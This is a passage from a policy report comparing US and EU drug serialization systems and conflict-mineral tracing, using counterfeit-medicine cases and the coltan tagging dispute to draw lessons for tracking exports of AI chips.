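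The EU code contains much the same information as the American one, but its serial number must be random. The chance of guessing a valid number must be below one in 10,000. If manufacturers numbered packs in sequence, a counterfeiter could work out the numbers of thousands of packs from a single genuine one.

Before a pack goes on sale, the company that holds the medicine's marketing authorization must ensure that the pack's code is in the database of each country where it intends to sell the pack. A central hub connects these databases. It doesn't store serial numbers, but it can forward a query, so a pharmacist in Spain can check a pack meant for Portugal. Nonprofit bodies set up by manufacturers and authorization holders run the system, and manufacturers pay for it.

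The main check happens when a pharmacist supplies the pack to a patient. The pharmacist scans the barcode, and the software searches for an active code with the same product code and serial number. If there is one, the pharmacist marks it as used, which the regulation calls decommissioning. Databases must answer at least 95% of queries within 300 milliseconds, not counting internet delays.

The software raises an alert if another pharmacist later scans a pack with the same number, or if a pack's number was never uploaded by a manufacturer. The database's operator must investigate the alert, and a pharmacist who has reason to believe that the pack is fake must withhold it and inform the authorities. Mistakes can also cause alerts, for example if a pharmacist scans the same pack twice.

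The regulation allows a pharmacist to reactivate a pack's code within ten days of marking it as used, for instance when a customer doesn't collect a prescription. The pack must not have left the pharmacy's possession, and the request must come from the same premises where the code was marked as used. Without these conditions, a counterfeiter with access to the system could make old codes valid again.

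Pharmacies and hospitals don't always check a pack when they give it to the patient. Hospitals may scan packs earlier, at any time after they receive them. During a technical failure, a pharmacist can write down the code, supply the medicine and check the code once the system works again. Patients then don't go without treatment, but a patient may already have taken the medicine by the time an alert appears.

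#### The seal and the wholesalers' checks

The EU also requires an anti-tampering device, such as a seal that tears when someone opens the box, because a code on the box can't show whether someone has replaced the tablets inside. The pharmacist has to check that the device is intact and scan the code. The DSCSA doesn't require such a device on individual packs. The FDA recommends tamper-evident tape and similar features on cases and pallets, where they mainly help a buyer decide whether to trust the aggregation record.

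EU wholesalers only have to scan packs that pharmacies or other wholesalers return to them, and packs from any supplier other than the manufacturer, the authorization holder, or a wholesaler that the holder has appointed in writing. The European Commission chose these cases because past incidents had shown a higher risk of fakes in them. A medicine that goes from the manufacturer to an appointed wholesaler and then to a pharmacy may therefore have its code checked only once, at the pharmacy.

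Wholesalers also mark codes as used when they export packs from the EU or send them for destruction. If someone later brings an exported pack back and sells it to a pharmacy, the pharmacist's scan will raise an alert.

### Three packs in both systems

Suppose a company sells the same medicine in the United States and the EU, through a wholesaler that sells to pharmacies. The table compares what happens to three packs in each system. The first is genuine and takes the normal route. The second is a fake with a code copied from a genuine pack. The third is genuine, but a dishonest wholesaler sells it to an unlicensed trader. This diverted pack has two rows because the outcome depends on where the trader sells it.

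| Pack | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, normal route | Reaches the patient; firms keep a record of each sale | Reaches the patient; the pharmacist marks the code as used |
| Fake with a copied code | Passes a check with the manufacturer; a buyer may notice missing documents or a duplicate number | The pharmacist who scans the number second gets an alert |
| Diverted and sold abroad | No automatic alert | No automatic alert |
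| Diverted, then sold to a pharmacy at home | An honest pharmacy refuses it because the trader has no license or valid documents | Usually passes the pharmacist's scan |

#### The genuine pack

In the United States, the manufacturer sends the pack's code to the wholesaler. The wholesaler checks the delivery against the data and later sends the code to the pharmacy. The pharmacist dispenses the pack without reporting it to anyone. In the EU, the manufacturer uploads the code, the wholesaler may never scan it, and the pharmacist checks the code and marks it as used.

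The patient gets the right medicine under both systems. In the US, the manufacturer will still confirm the pack's serial number as one of its own after the medicine has been used, but in the EU the number is no longer valid by then. This explains most of the difference in how the two systems treat the other packs.

#### The copied code

If an American pharmacist asks the manufacturer about the fake, the manufacturer will say the code is valid, because it belongs to a pack the manufacturer made. FDA's *Verification Systems Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2023) therefore warns that a product may be suspect or illegitimate even when the manufacturer can verify its code.

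The documents offer more protection. An honest pharmacy won't buy from a seller without a license, so the counterfeiter has to sell through a licensed firm that is careless or dishonest. If that firm invents a purchase, a trace would probably expose it, because the supposed supplier would have no record of the sale. A buyer that receives both the fake and the original could also notice the duplicate number. But if the packs go to different pharmacies, each pharmacy sees only one pack, with a plausible number and documents. The fake is then likely to reach a patient unless something else looks wrong, such as the printing on the box.

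The EU system is much better at this. Suppose the counterfeiter puts the same code on 500 fakes. If pharmacists scan them all, at most one will pass, and the rest will raise alerts. None will pass if a pharmacist has already dispensed the original.

The remaining weakness is that the first pack to pass may be a fake. A patient then gets the fake, and the alert appears when another pharmacist scans the genuine pack. The alert shows a problem with the number, but investigators have to examine the packs to find out which is real. Wholesalers' checks don't solve this because they normally leave the code active, so both packs can pass them until a pharmacist dispenses one.

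#### The diverted pack

If the trader sells the diverted pack abroad, neither system raises an alarm. In the United States, the last record lists the dishonest wholesaler as the owner. In the EU, the code remains active because nobody has scanned it. A mass-balance check on the wholesaler could reveal the missing pack, but neither system runs one automatically. The EU database also lacks the purchase and sales records that an auditor would need.

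Now suppose the trader offers the pack to a pharmacy in the United States. An honest pharmacy has to refuse it, because the trader has no license and can't supply valid documents. If a licensed firm supplies false documents for the trader, the pharmacy has little reason to be suspicious, and only a trace would show that the recorded sales don't form an unbroken chain.

In the EU, the pack would normally pass the scan because it is genuine, its seal is intact and its code is active. EU law also requires wholesalers to have a license, which may stop the sale earlier, but the scan doesn't check for one. If the authorization holder learns of the pack's loss and knows its serial number, it must mark the pack as stolen, and the next scan will raise an alert. But someone has to report the loss first, and the dishonest wholesaler has no reason to do so.

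If the trader instead buys the pack from a patient, an EU pharmacist has already marked its code as used, so the next pharmacist to scan it gets an alert. In the US, the manufacturer would still confirm the number, and the pharmacy would again have to rely on the documents. The EU system is therefore good at catching diversion after the pharmacy's scan but poor at catching it earlier.

This is a reasonable design for protecting patients. FDA's *Definitions of Suspect Product and Illegitimate Product for Verification Obligations* (2023) interprets "diverted" to cover products that leave the US supply chain and come back, and products labeled for foreign markets that someone brings into it. That doesn't include a pack that leaves and never returns. Smuggled AI chips also move out of the supply chain, and neither drug system was built to detect that.

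### Which of the four tracking questions do they answer?

The EU system is better than the American one at showing whether a pack is genuine. Pharmacists in the EU check nearly every pack shortly before a patient uses it, and an active code with an intact seal is good evidence, though not proof, that the pack is genuine. American firms check far fewer packs with the manufacturer, and a positive reply shows only that the number is real.

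The US system is better than the EU's for finding out who has owned a pack. A successful trace identifies every owner from the manufacturer to the pharmacy, though not the logistics firms in between. EU databases log every operation on a pack's code and the user who performed it, and national authorities can request this log. However, a sale between two firms isn't an operation on the code, so for many packs the log may contain little more than the upload of the code and the pharmacist's scan.

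Neither system can show where a pack is now. A US trace leads to the last recorded owner, which may have dispensed the pack months ago. An EU official can find out whether a pharmacist has dispensed a pack, but until that happens, the database may show only the country where the company meant to sell it.

The US system partly establishes whether the holder is allowed to have the pack, since both parties to every sale must be authorized. The EU system verifies its users' identities and roles, but a successful scan doesn't establish that the pharmacy bought the pack lawfully. Neither system needs very strict checks on this because a licensed pharmacy may stock most prescription medicines, and a doctor's prescription determines which patient may have them. The export rules for AI chips also depend on where the buyer is headquartered and who uses the chip, which neither a list of past sales nor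 an active code would reveal.

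## Have drug serialization laws kept fake and diverted medicines out?

Serialization has probably made it harder to sell fake medicines to pharmacies, but the evidence from both the United States and the EU is weak. American regulators delayed enforcing package-level tracing until 2025, so the best-documented fraud happened under looser rules. European pharmacists have scanned packs since 2019, but in 2024 the European Commission concluded that it could not yet assess the effect.

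### Why US tracing started late

The DSCSA gave the drug industry ten years to prepare, but the FDA soon began granting extra time. It postponed enforcement of parts of the law in December 2014 and again in June 2017, when it gave manufacturers another year to start printing codes on packs, according to Pink Sheet's *As Supply Chain Partners Ramp Up For November DSCSA Deadline* (2023).

Package-level tracing became a legal requirement in November 2023. Three months earlier, the FDA said it would not enforce most of the new rules for another year because firms' systems might need longer "to stabilize and be fully interoperable", according to *FDA gives firms one-year reprieve*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A manufacturer can print codes alone, but tracing requires every buyer's software to read every supplier's files. In a 2021 industry survey, half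 of manufacturers and distributors said they were exchanging data in the standard electronic format, while distributors and pharmacies were not exchanging any, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules* (2024).

The extra year wasn't enough. Firms told the FDA that electronic records were still missing or wrong, and that this could delay deliveries of medicines already in short supply (Mondaq's *FDA Issues Exemptions From November 27, 2024 Compliance Deadline*). A wholesaler that follows the rules can't sell a box until the box's data are right, so a software error can keep genuine medicine from patients. In October 2024 the FDA therefore moved the deadline to May 2025 for manufacturers, August for wholesalers and November for larger pharmacies. Staggering the deadlines gave each group time to fix its systems after its suppliers had finished,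 according to the trade magazine RXinsider's *What's The BUZZ?*. Firms qualified for the extra time only if they had connected their systems with their trading partners or could document that they had tried, as the law firm Quarles explains in *FDA Issues Broad Exemptions from DSCSA Enhanced Drug Distribution Security Requirements*.

The FDA gave small pharmacies more time because they complained about the cost of the technology and the work of setting up data links with suppliers. It first exempted them until November 2026, and in August 2026 it added another year to assess whether they can afford the software and fit it into their work. The DSCSA requires this assessment. The FDA opened the survey for it along with the extension, almost 13 years after the law passed, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* (2026). Small pharmacies must still buy only coded products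 from authorized sellers.

### FDA enforcement

The FDA's usual public response to a serious violation is a warning letter, which tells a firm to correct its conduct or risk legal action. By June 2025 the FDA had sent such letters to three wholesalers under the DSCSA (Eglovitch, *FDA warns Sterling Distributors for multiple DSCSA violations*, 2025). In April 2026 it sent one to a medical spa in Texas, apparently the first to a business that gives medicines to patients, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA Issues First Drug Supply Chain Security Act Warning Letter* (2026). So few letters in over a decade could mean that firms mostly comply, or that the FDA rarely checks.

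The first letter, FDA's *McKesson Corporation Headquarters* (2019), concerned one of the largest American wholesalers. In 2016 three pharmacies in Michigan found that five bottles labeled as oxycodone, an opioid, contained other pills, mostly a common painkiller. McKesson concluded that someone had probably swapped the tablets while the company had the bottles. The FDA objected that McKesson could not show it had searched for other affected bottles or warned its customers. Serial numbers would not have exposed the swap, because the bottles were genuine.

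FDA's *Sterling Distributors* (2025), a letter to a Florida wholesaler, describes a trace that failed because one company would not cooperate. A patient returned a product to a pharmacy in December 2024, and the manufacturer identified it from photographs as a counterfeit. Sterling had supplied it without a license to distribute prescription drugs in Florida. The company could not show that it had answered a subpoena from Arkansas or questions from Mississippi. When FDA inspectors asked for its transaction records, it replied that it "does not maintain such records in the ordinary course". It kept selling products from the same lot for almost two months after the pharmacy's complaint. Its customers could have avoided this by checking its license before buying.

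The Texas case is the most relevant to chips because the FDA used a mass-balance test. According to FDA's *Pure Indulgence Aesthetics* (2026), inspectors asked AbbVie, which makes Botox, how much it had sold to the spa. The spa's patient records showed that staff had recorded giving patients far more Botox than AbbVie had sold it, and the FDA concluded that the rest came from unauthorized sources. Inspectors also found an unlabeled vial in the trash, and a laboratory confirmed that it contained Botox's active ingredient.

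That comparison used no serial numbers. It worked because the spa could not easily make the FDA's two records match. AbbVie kept one, and the other was a set of medical files that the spa needed for its own work. The spa placed an unusually large order with AbbVie on December 2, 2025, but the inspectors had already arrived.

### The resold HIV medicines

In August 2020 a pharmacy in Brawley, California, told the drug company Gilead Sciences that a customer had opened a bottle of Biktarvy, a daily HIV pill, and found Tylenol. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*.

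Gilead sued the following July. It eventually accused 140 companies and individuals in 13 states of selling pharmacies 85,247 bottles worth more than $250 million (Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients*, 2021). Safe Chain and several other defendants denied knowingly selling counterfeits (Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication*, 2022). In 2024 Safe Chain settled with Gilead and accepted a ban on buying certain Gilead products (Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*).

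Calling these bottles "counterfeit" is slightly misleading. BioSpace's *Gilead Identifies 'Kingpins' Behind HIV Drug Counterfeit Ring* notes that the term can include genuine medicine with false documents or altered packaging. Members of the network bought HIV medicine from patients, removed the pharmacy labels and sold the bottles back to wholesalers. Some bottles still held the right pills and others held something else, so the case involved both diversion and counterfeiting, sometimes in the same box.

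Most of the detail about Safe Chain comes from a criminal trial. *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, reports that the company's owners, brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, paid more than $92.8 million for over 28,000 bottles of medicine between April 2020 and September 2021. One supplier testified that he bought medicine from patients on the street and once shipped it in a diaper box he had found. Many bottles arrived dirty or unsealed. One patient unknowingly took an antipsychotic from his HIV medicine bottle and lost consciousness for 24 hours.

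A jury convicted the brothers in October 2025, and in March 2026 they received sentences of 18 and 20 years. They have appealed. Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, misbranding and trafficking in medical products with false documents. These charges carry much heavier consequences than the warning letter the FDA sent Safe Chain in 2023, almost two years after the sales ended.

#### The false documents

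When Safe Chain bought the bottles, sellers still had to supply a full transaction history. A bottle from the street had no lawful history, so someone had to invent one. Trial exhibits collected in Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* show that in August 2020 Charles Boyd told a supplier, Boulevard 9229, what sequence its document should show, starting with the manufacturer and an authorized distributor. Two months later, Adam Brosius, another Safe Chain owner, joked with Boyd about disputed Boulevard documents, "just fill in whatever info you want".

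Ordinary checks would have exposed the suppliers. According to FDA's *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC* (2023), Boulevard's license was fraudulent, and the FDA had no record that Boulevard or another supplier, Gentek, had ever filed the required annual license reports. Safe Chain's written procedure for vetting suppliers even linked to the FDA's public database of these reports. The company's compliance director repeatedly raised concerns, but the owners ignored her and dealt with the suppliers without her knowledge. In the Supermicro-linked case, prosecutors similarly allege that senior insiders worked around the compliance team.

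Gilead could recognize false documents by comparing them with its own sales records. In October 2020 it told Safe Chain that the history of one lot did not match those records. In April 2021 it concluded from the documents that none of the Gilead medicines Safe Chain held were legitimate. Spotting the false documents was not enough to stop Safe Chain's sales, which continued until September 2021.

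#### Would serialization have stopped it?

In 2020, manufacturers already had to print serial numbers on their packs, but sellers did not yet have to pass those numbers on. If Boulevard had sold the same bottles under today's rules and listed their genuine serial numbers, Gilead would still have confirmed the numbers to anyone who asked.

A trace would have worked better, because no supplier's records would have matched Boulevard's. Investigators could also have found which pharmacy originally bought each bottle, and perhaps which patients were selling their medicine. But nobody would have run the trace until something looked wrong, so serial numbers would probably have shortened the scheme without preventing its first sales.

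The EU's check would have caught many more of the resold bottles, since a pharmacist had already dispensed each one. To avoid alerts, the sellers would have needed labels with unused numbers, which are harder to get than empty bottles.

The seal mattered more than the serial number for detecting bottles with the wrong contents. In one lot of Biktarvy, someone had replaced the original seal under the cap with a fake one, and the FDA thought a physical examination might have kept that lot off the market. Safe Chain's customers returned some bottles because of their condition, but the company kept buying from the same suppliers.

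### Counterfeit Ozempic

FDA (2025) lists three alerts about counterfeit Ozempic, an injectable diabetes drug from Novo Nordisk, that had reached the legitimate US supply chain. These were imitations, not old packs resold. In each alert, the FDA gave buyers a different way to recognize the fakes, which affects how useful serial numbers would have been.

| Date of alert | Amount seized | How to recognize the fakes | Would asking Novo Nordisk about the serial number have exposed them? |
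|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Thousands of units | One lot number combined with one serial number | Yes, if the number was invented; not necessarily, if it was copied from a genuine pack |
| April 2025 | Several hundred | A genuine lot number with serial numbers beginning 51746517 | It should have, because the serial numbers were not legitimate |
| December 2025 | Dozens | A genuine lot number, with text in the wrong place on the pen's label | Unclear; the FDA published no serial number |

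The 2023 fakes are close to an ideal case for the EU system. If the counterfeiters printed the same number on thousands of boxes, at most one box would have passed a European pharmacist's scan.

Counterfeit Ozempic in April 2025 had a real lot number but illegitimate serial numbers, according to HealthDay's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (2025). Serialization is meant to catch such fakes, which a check of the lot number alone would have missed. Yet several hundred units were in the supply chain when Novo Nordisk alerted the FDA, which seized them six days later. The FDA has not explained how the company learned of them. A serial-number query may have revealed them, in which case the system worked, though late.

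The amounts seized fell from thousands to dozens as the tracing rules came into force. This drop doesn't show that the rules worked, because three seizures are too few to establish a trend and include only what investigators found. The last batch is mildly discouraging because Novo Nordisk reported it in November 2025, after the deadlines for manufacturers and wholesalers had passed.

The FDA's main advice to pharmacies was to buy Ozempic only from Novo Nordisk's authorized distributors. That is stricter than the DSCSA, which allows purchases from any licensed wholesaler. Buying directly from a short list of known sellers removes the intermediaries who could introduce a fake, without relying on software.

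### What the EU system has found

The system European pharmacists use covers about 10 billion packs a year in 31 countries, according to the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO, 2025), which runs the central hub. Greece joined in 2025 and Italy in 2026.

Many packs still leave the pharmacy without the required scan. In September 2023, pharmacies and hospitals failed to mark 26% of packs as used, according to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024). By December 2025 that share had fallen to 10%, as Queirós of EMVO reports in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. At that rate, about a billion packs a year would go unmarked. Hospitals find it slow to scan packs one by one, and some pharmacists admitted to skipping the scan because it produced too many alerts that might be false.

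In the early period of Europe's medicine verification system, about 3% of scans raised false alerts, according to figures in RAPS's *40% of manufacturers fail to connect*. The overall alert rate had fallen to 0.08% by December 2025, still above EMVO's target of 0.05%. The main causes of false alerts are wrong data from manufacturers, faulty scanners and pharmacists who scan a pack twice. To keep medicine available, regulators initially let pharmacists dispense packs that raised alerts if they examined the packaging first. Six countries still allowed this in March 2024. In those countries, a counterfeit with convincing packaging could reach a patient even after the system had flagged it.

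Confirmed fakes are very rare by comparison. The European Medicines Agency, which handles medicines authorized for the whole EU, counted 11 confirmed cases between 2019 and the Commission's 2024 report. It had counted 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016. These figures don't establish a decline, because the earlier one covers suspected cases and the later one only confirmed cases. A case can also involve one pack or thousands. No central record exists for medicines authorized by individual countries.

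#### Measuring the effect

The European Commission found that it could not firmly assess the law's impact, because countries had not fully implemented it and they reported fakes in different ways. It still said the law had made it harder to bring illegal products into pharmacies and had given investigators useful data. Both claims are plausible, but the Commission did not quantify either.

There may have been little room for improvement. Every national authority that answered the Commission's survey considered its legal supply chain safe before the rules began. If fakes in pharmacies were already rare, even a very effective system would prevent few cases, and researchers would struggle to distinguish its effect from chance. Deterrence adds to the difficulty because there is no record of counterfeiters who give up on pharmacies.

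Counting detected fakes can also mislead, since a new scanner may find more in its first year simply because nobody was looking before. A better study would buy random packs from pharmacies before and after the rules began and test them in a laboratory, or compare countries that joined at different times. Italy joined late, so it could be useful for that comparison if its authorities recorded fakes in the same way as their neighbors. Turkey had a national system before the EU did, but a fall in fakes there would raise the same questions about how officials counted them and what else changed. The Commission's evaluation contains no comparison of this kind, so it doesn't support a causal claim in either direction.

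#### Fakes sold online

Most fakes that European authorities detect are outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorized websites. No pharmacist scans the pills that these sites send to customers. Licensed online pharmacies do take part in the verification system and display a common EU logo so that customers can recognize them.

The Commission counts it as a success that illegal products now tend to stay in illegal channels, and for people who buy medicine at a pharmacy, it is. But counterfeiters who can't sell to pharmacies may sell more online, so fewer fakes in pharmacies would not necessarily mean fewer fakes overall. The law was written to protect pharmacy customers, and a fair evaluation would count any benefit to them separately from the number of fakes sold online.

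Diverted medicine can also move in the other direction. The Commission cites a colon-cancer medicine that thieves stole from hospitals and tampered with before wholesalers distributed it under false credentials. Investigators are supposed to be able to reconstruct a pack's route across borders, but national authorities can't immediately get the full record from other countries. Some manufacturers want the system to start tracking packs, and some national authorities hope this would help them manage shortages.

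### Lessons for AI chips

The most important difference between drugs and chips is that most pharmacies want to reject a fake, while a smuggler's customer wants the chip. In the McKesson, Safe Chain and Sterling cases, a pharmacist or patient noticed the wrong product and complained. A smuggler's customer who receives a working H200 has no reason to complain, and would skip the delivery scan if a registry required one.

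A chip registry would therefore have to treat a missing scan as a warning sign, whereas the EU system mostly looks for failed scans. Missing scans are much harder to interpret. Around a tenth of European packs had no scan in late 2025, probably mostly for innocent reasons, such as hospital staff being too busy. Chips are far fewer and more valuable, so an inspector could investigate a larger share of missing scans, but would still need to find the chip or at least someone who has to explain its absence.

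Duplicate serial numbers would also be less useful, because they can be detected only if someone scans both the fake and the original. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, inspectors could have scanned every relabeled replica without finding a duplicate, since nobody was going to scan the real servers in China.

Comparing independent records transfers much better to AI chips. Gilead checked Safe Chain's documents against its own sales, and the FDA checked the spa's treatments against AbbVie's sales. Nvidia and the server makers could check their customers' inventories against their own sales, and they have fewer products to follow than a drug company. The second record has to come from someone with a reason to keep it accurate, as the borrowers in China had when they listed servers as collateral. An inventory that a front company writes for an inspector is about as unreliable as Boulevard 9229's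 transaction histories.

A chip registry should avoid some of the American delays, because much of the trouble came from connecting manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies that had never exchanged such data, and a registry would have far fewer firms to connect. But the DSCSA's longest exemption is for small companies at the end of the chain, based on how many qualified staff they have. For pharmacies, this reasonably spares family businesses an expensive software project. Copying it for chips would be a mistake, because a front company with hardly any staff can order $170 million of servers.

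## How does conflict-mineral tracing work, and has it worked?

Companies trace minerals to learn who profited from them. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) raise money by taxing the mining and trade of tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, which US law calls conflict minerals. Tantalum from a rebel-held mine works as well as any other tantalum, just as a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one.

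Tracing has a poor record. Since 2024, large amounts of ore from rebel-held mines have entered the legal trade, apparently often under official tags. Most American companies that investigate the origin of their minerals can't determine it. Some evidence suggests that armed groups lost influence at mines that used tagging, but violence increased around gold mines.

### What the laws require

The US law is section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) how companies are supposed to comply.

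Suppose a listed company makes laptops. It first checks whether its products need any of the four minerals. They do, because laptops contain tantalum capacitors. The company then makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", typically by surveying its suppliers to find out which smelters processed the metal. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the DRC or a neighboring country, and not from scrap, it must carry out due diligence, which means investigating their source and chain of custody. Unless it rules out those countries, it publishes a conflict minerals report alongside its basic disclosure form.

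A company that discovers that its purchases supported an armed group only has to report it, as Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The law doesn't ban such purchases. Congress hoped that publicity would lead companies to avoid tainted suppliers, so that armed groups would lose income.

A federal appeals court weakened this approach in 2014 by ruling that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then told companies that they didn't have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit of their report only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. Shoppers and investors therefore have to work out from a technical filing whether a company has found its products to be conflict-free.

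The SEC rule calls for companies to follow a recognized standard for due diligence. The main standard is guidance that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began developing in 2010 with governments, companies and campaigners. Companies that follow it should set up internal controls, identify risks and respond to them, have independent auditors check key points in the supply chain, and report each year. They should keep buying from a risky area if they can reduce the risk, but stop if their purchases support an armed group. The OECD included the advice to keep buying because a general boycott would also hurt miners who have nothing to do with the fighting.

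The EU adopted its own regulation in 2017, and it has applied to importers since January 2021. It requires due diligence from companies that import more than certain amounts of the same four minerals, as ores or metals, and it covers conflict zones anywhere in the world. Like the American law, it doesn't prohibit purchases from those zones. It also excludes finished goods, so it doesn't require a company that imports servers into the EU to investigate the tantalum inside them.

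### Why smelters became the control point

A Congolese official estimated that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four minerals, many of them small sites where people dig by hand. At the other end of the supply chain, 1,017 companies filed reports with the SEC in 2023. There are far fewer smelters in between. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, reports that eight smelters processed most of the coltan (tantalum ore) that Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand.

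The smelter is also the last place where anyone can connect the material to a mine. Coltan arrives in bags, mixed with other rock that can help a laboratory identify its origin. The smelter combines ore from many mines and uses heat and acid to remove everything except the metal, so buyers of the tantalum powder have to rely on the smelter's records.

Most of the evidence about the steps up to this point comes from two industry schemes. ITSCI, which began in 2010, covers the route from the mine. Government agents attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore, and the number is supposed to link the bag to its mine and to later holders. In 2022 ITSCI had 120 permanent local staff for about 2,500 mining sites, or roughly one for every 20 sites.

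The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) arranges audits of smelters. Its auditors examine how a smelter investigates its suppliers, and when ore comes from a high-risk area, they review the smelter's assessment of whether the mines could plausibly have produced that ore. These audits matter because the SEC rule lets a company rely on a smelter's "conflict-free" status from a recognized industry group. In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), Global Witness objects that industry helped design, finance and run such schemes.

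The US government has done little to check the auditors. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department assess the accuracy of private audits under the law and set standards for them. Commerce had not done so by February 2023.

### The dispute over Nzibira

In 2022 Global Witness accused ITSCI of letting companies launder minerals from mines where militias were present or children worked. According to Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*, Global Witness said that up to 90% of the minerals that entered the scheme in the Nzibira mining area of South Kivu, a Congolese province, in the first quarter of 2021 came from mines that had not been validated for security and human rights. Global Witness reported similar problems at ten other locations.

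The figure came from a mass-balance test. Global Witness compared the weight of ore tagged at the local trading center with the amount that the area's validated mines could produce. Validated mines are those that government inspectors have rated "green". For example, if the center tagged 100 tonnes while the green mines produced 10, the other 90 tonnes must have come from elsewhere. The investigators also did about 90 interviews for the report.

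ITSCI (2022) replied that about 25 mines around Nzibira belonged to its scheme, but Global Witness had counted only the seven or so with a green rating. In the example above, if the other 18 mines produced 80 tonnes, only 10 tonnes would be unexplained. ITSCI added that all the government's validations had expired, so a missing rating was weak evidence about conditions at a mine. It also said that the tonnages Global Witness gave for Lubuhu, another trading center, were much higher than those ITSCI had recorded.

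Global Witness replied later that year that ITSCI was unwilling to address its failures, and urged companies to pressure it. Two years later, ITSCI (2024) repeated its argument about the 25 mines. It also cited an independent assessor, who had made extra checks after allegations about another province and found the scheme "fully aligned" with the OECD guidance. That finding mainly concerns ITSCI's procedures, and a scheme with good procedures can still tag ore from the wrong mine.

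ITSCI's objection has some merit. The 90% figure measures how much ore came from mines without a green rating, and some of those mines may have been safe. But by ITSCI's own account, inspectors had last visited the area more than three years earlier, and as far as ITSCI knew, some of the mines had never appeared in a validation decree. Buyers therefore could not take a tag as proof of a recent government inspection.

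Comparing each mine's production with the tags issued for it could settle most of the argument. Global Witness has since asked for this data on Rwanda, but ITSCI refused on grounds of confidentiality, arguing that the OECD guidance protects commercial information. That may be right, but without the data outsiders have to trust ITSCI's plausibility checks.

ITSCI publicly reported 1,325 incidents in 2021, of which 876 concerned the chain of custody, including misused tags and implausible quantities. ITSCI regards this as evidence of transparency, and a scheme that reported no incidents in eastern Congo would be hard to believe. The incidents also show that bags and tags often don't match.

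Local staff may sometimes do more good than the tags. ITSCI reports that in early 2024 a committee of officials and residents, set up with its support, met the leader of an armed group near the Lukoma mine, which was not part of the tagging scheme. By ITSCI's account, he agreed to leave the area and later kept his fighters out of the mines.

### Coltan from mines held by M23

The tracing system faced a much larger test in April 2024, when M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured the mines around Rubaya. These mines produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. UN experts estimate that M23 has earned $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan, the ore that contains tantalum.

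ITSCI suspended tagging around Rubaya in May 2024, as the OECD guidance recommends. It had also suspended tagging there in March and December 2023, but resumed each time when security improved. This time it has not resumed, so no bag from Rubaya should have a valid ITSCI tag.

The ore went to Rwanda, where mines also produce coltan and ITSCI still issued tags. UN experts concluded that the rebels had fraudulently exported at least 150 tonnes in 2024, and called this the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chain on record (Reuters, *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report*, 2025). Global Witness cites a much higher UN estimate of over 120 tonnes a month between May and October of that year. By mid-2025 the experts were describing "unprecedented levels" of smuggling (*Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN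 says*). A Rwandan government spokesperson said the experts misrepresented the country's security concerns.

Four traders told Global Witness that they sold Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members in Rwanda and that it then received ITSCI tags. One smuggler said the exporting company attached the tags in Kigali, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". In at least two cases the buyers attached tags themselves, although this is the job of government officials. Another smuggler said he could phone the mining authorities and get as many tags as he needed.

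ITSCI (2026) denies that officials have unlimited tags and says it distributes them every two weeks, in numbers based on what each mine could plausibly produce. This is sensible, because a smuggler then needs a mine with spare tags, but it works only if ITSCI's estimates are accurate and it acts on them. According to Global Witness, ITSCI admitted the exporter Space Mining in 2024 even though ITSCI's own assessment had found that estimated supply from three of the company's four suppliers was well above their recorded production. ITSCI suspended Space Mining in October 2025.

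ITSCI also complains that Global Witness hasn't linked any specific shipment to the financing of conflict. That is a fair criticism of a report that relies on smugglers' testimony and trade data. However, UN experts have reached similar conclusions about at least one exporter, the Rwandan company Boss Mining Solution. They found that it bought minerals smuggled from rebel-held areas, according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*.

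#### Comparing tags with exports

Trade figures give a rough check on these accounts. Between 2023 and 2024, Rwanda's exports of ITSCI-tagged coltan rose by almost exactly as much as its total coltan exports, and nearly every official export had a tag. If Rubaya coltan left Rwanda through official channels that year, most of it must have had ITSCI tags.

In 2025, however, ITSCI-tagged exports from Rwanda fell by 13% to 2,038 tonnes, while other countries reported importing 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda, 12% more than the year before. ITSCI had not traced the remaining 1,226 tonnes, or 38% of the total. ITSCI (2026) argues that the increase therefore can't have come from its supply chains. That is correct, but the 2,038 tagged tonnes could still have included smuggled ore that took the place of Rwandan ore.

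Some of the gap arose because exporters changed schemes. ITSCI has suspended six exporters for failing to show adequate due diligence, and at least two later worked with a competitor, Better Mining. Traders told Global Witness that both companies had bought Rubaya coltan while working with Better Mining. Better Mining denies tagging such coltan and says Global Witness hasn't provided evidence that any entered its system.

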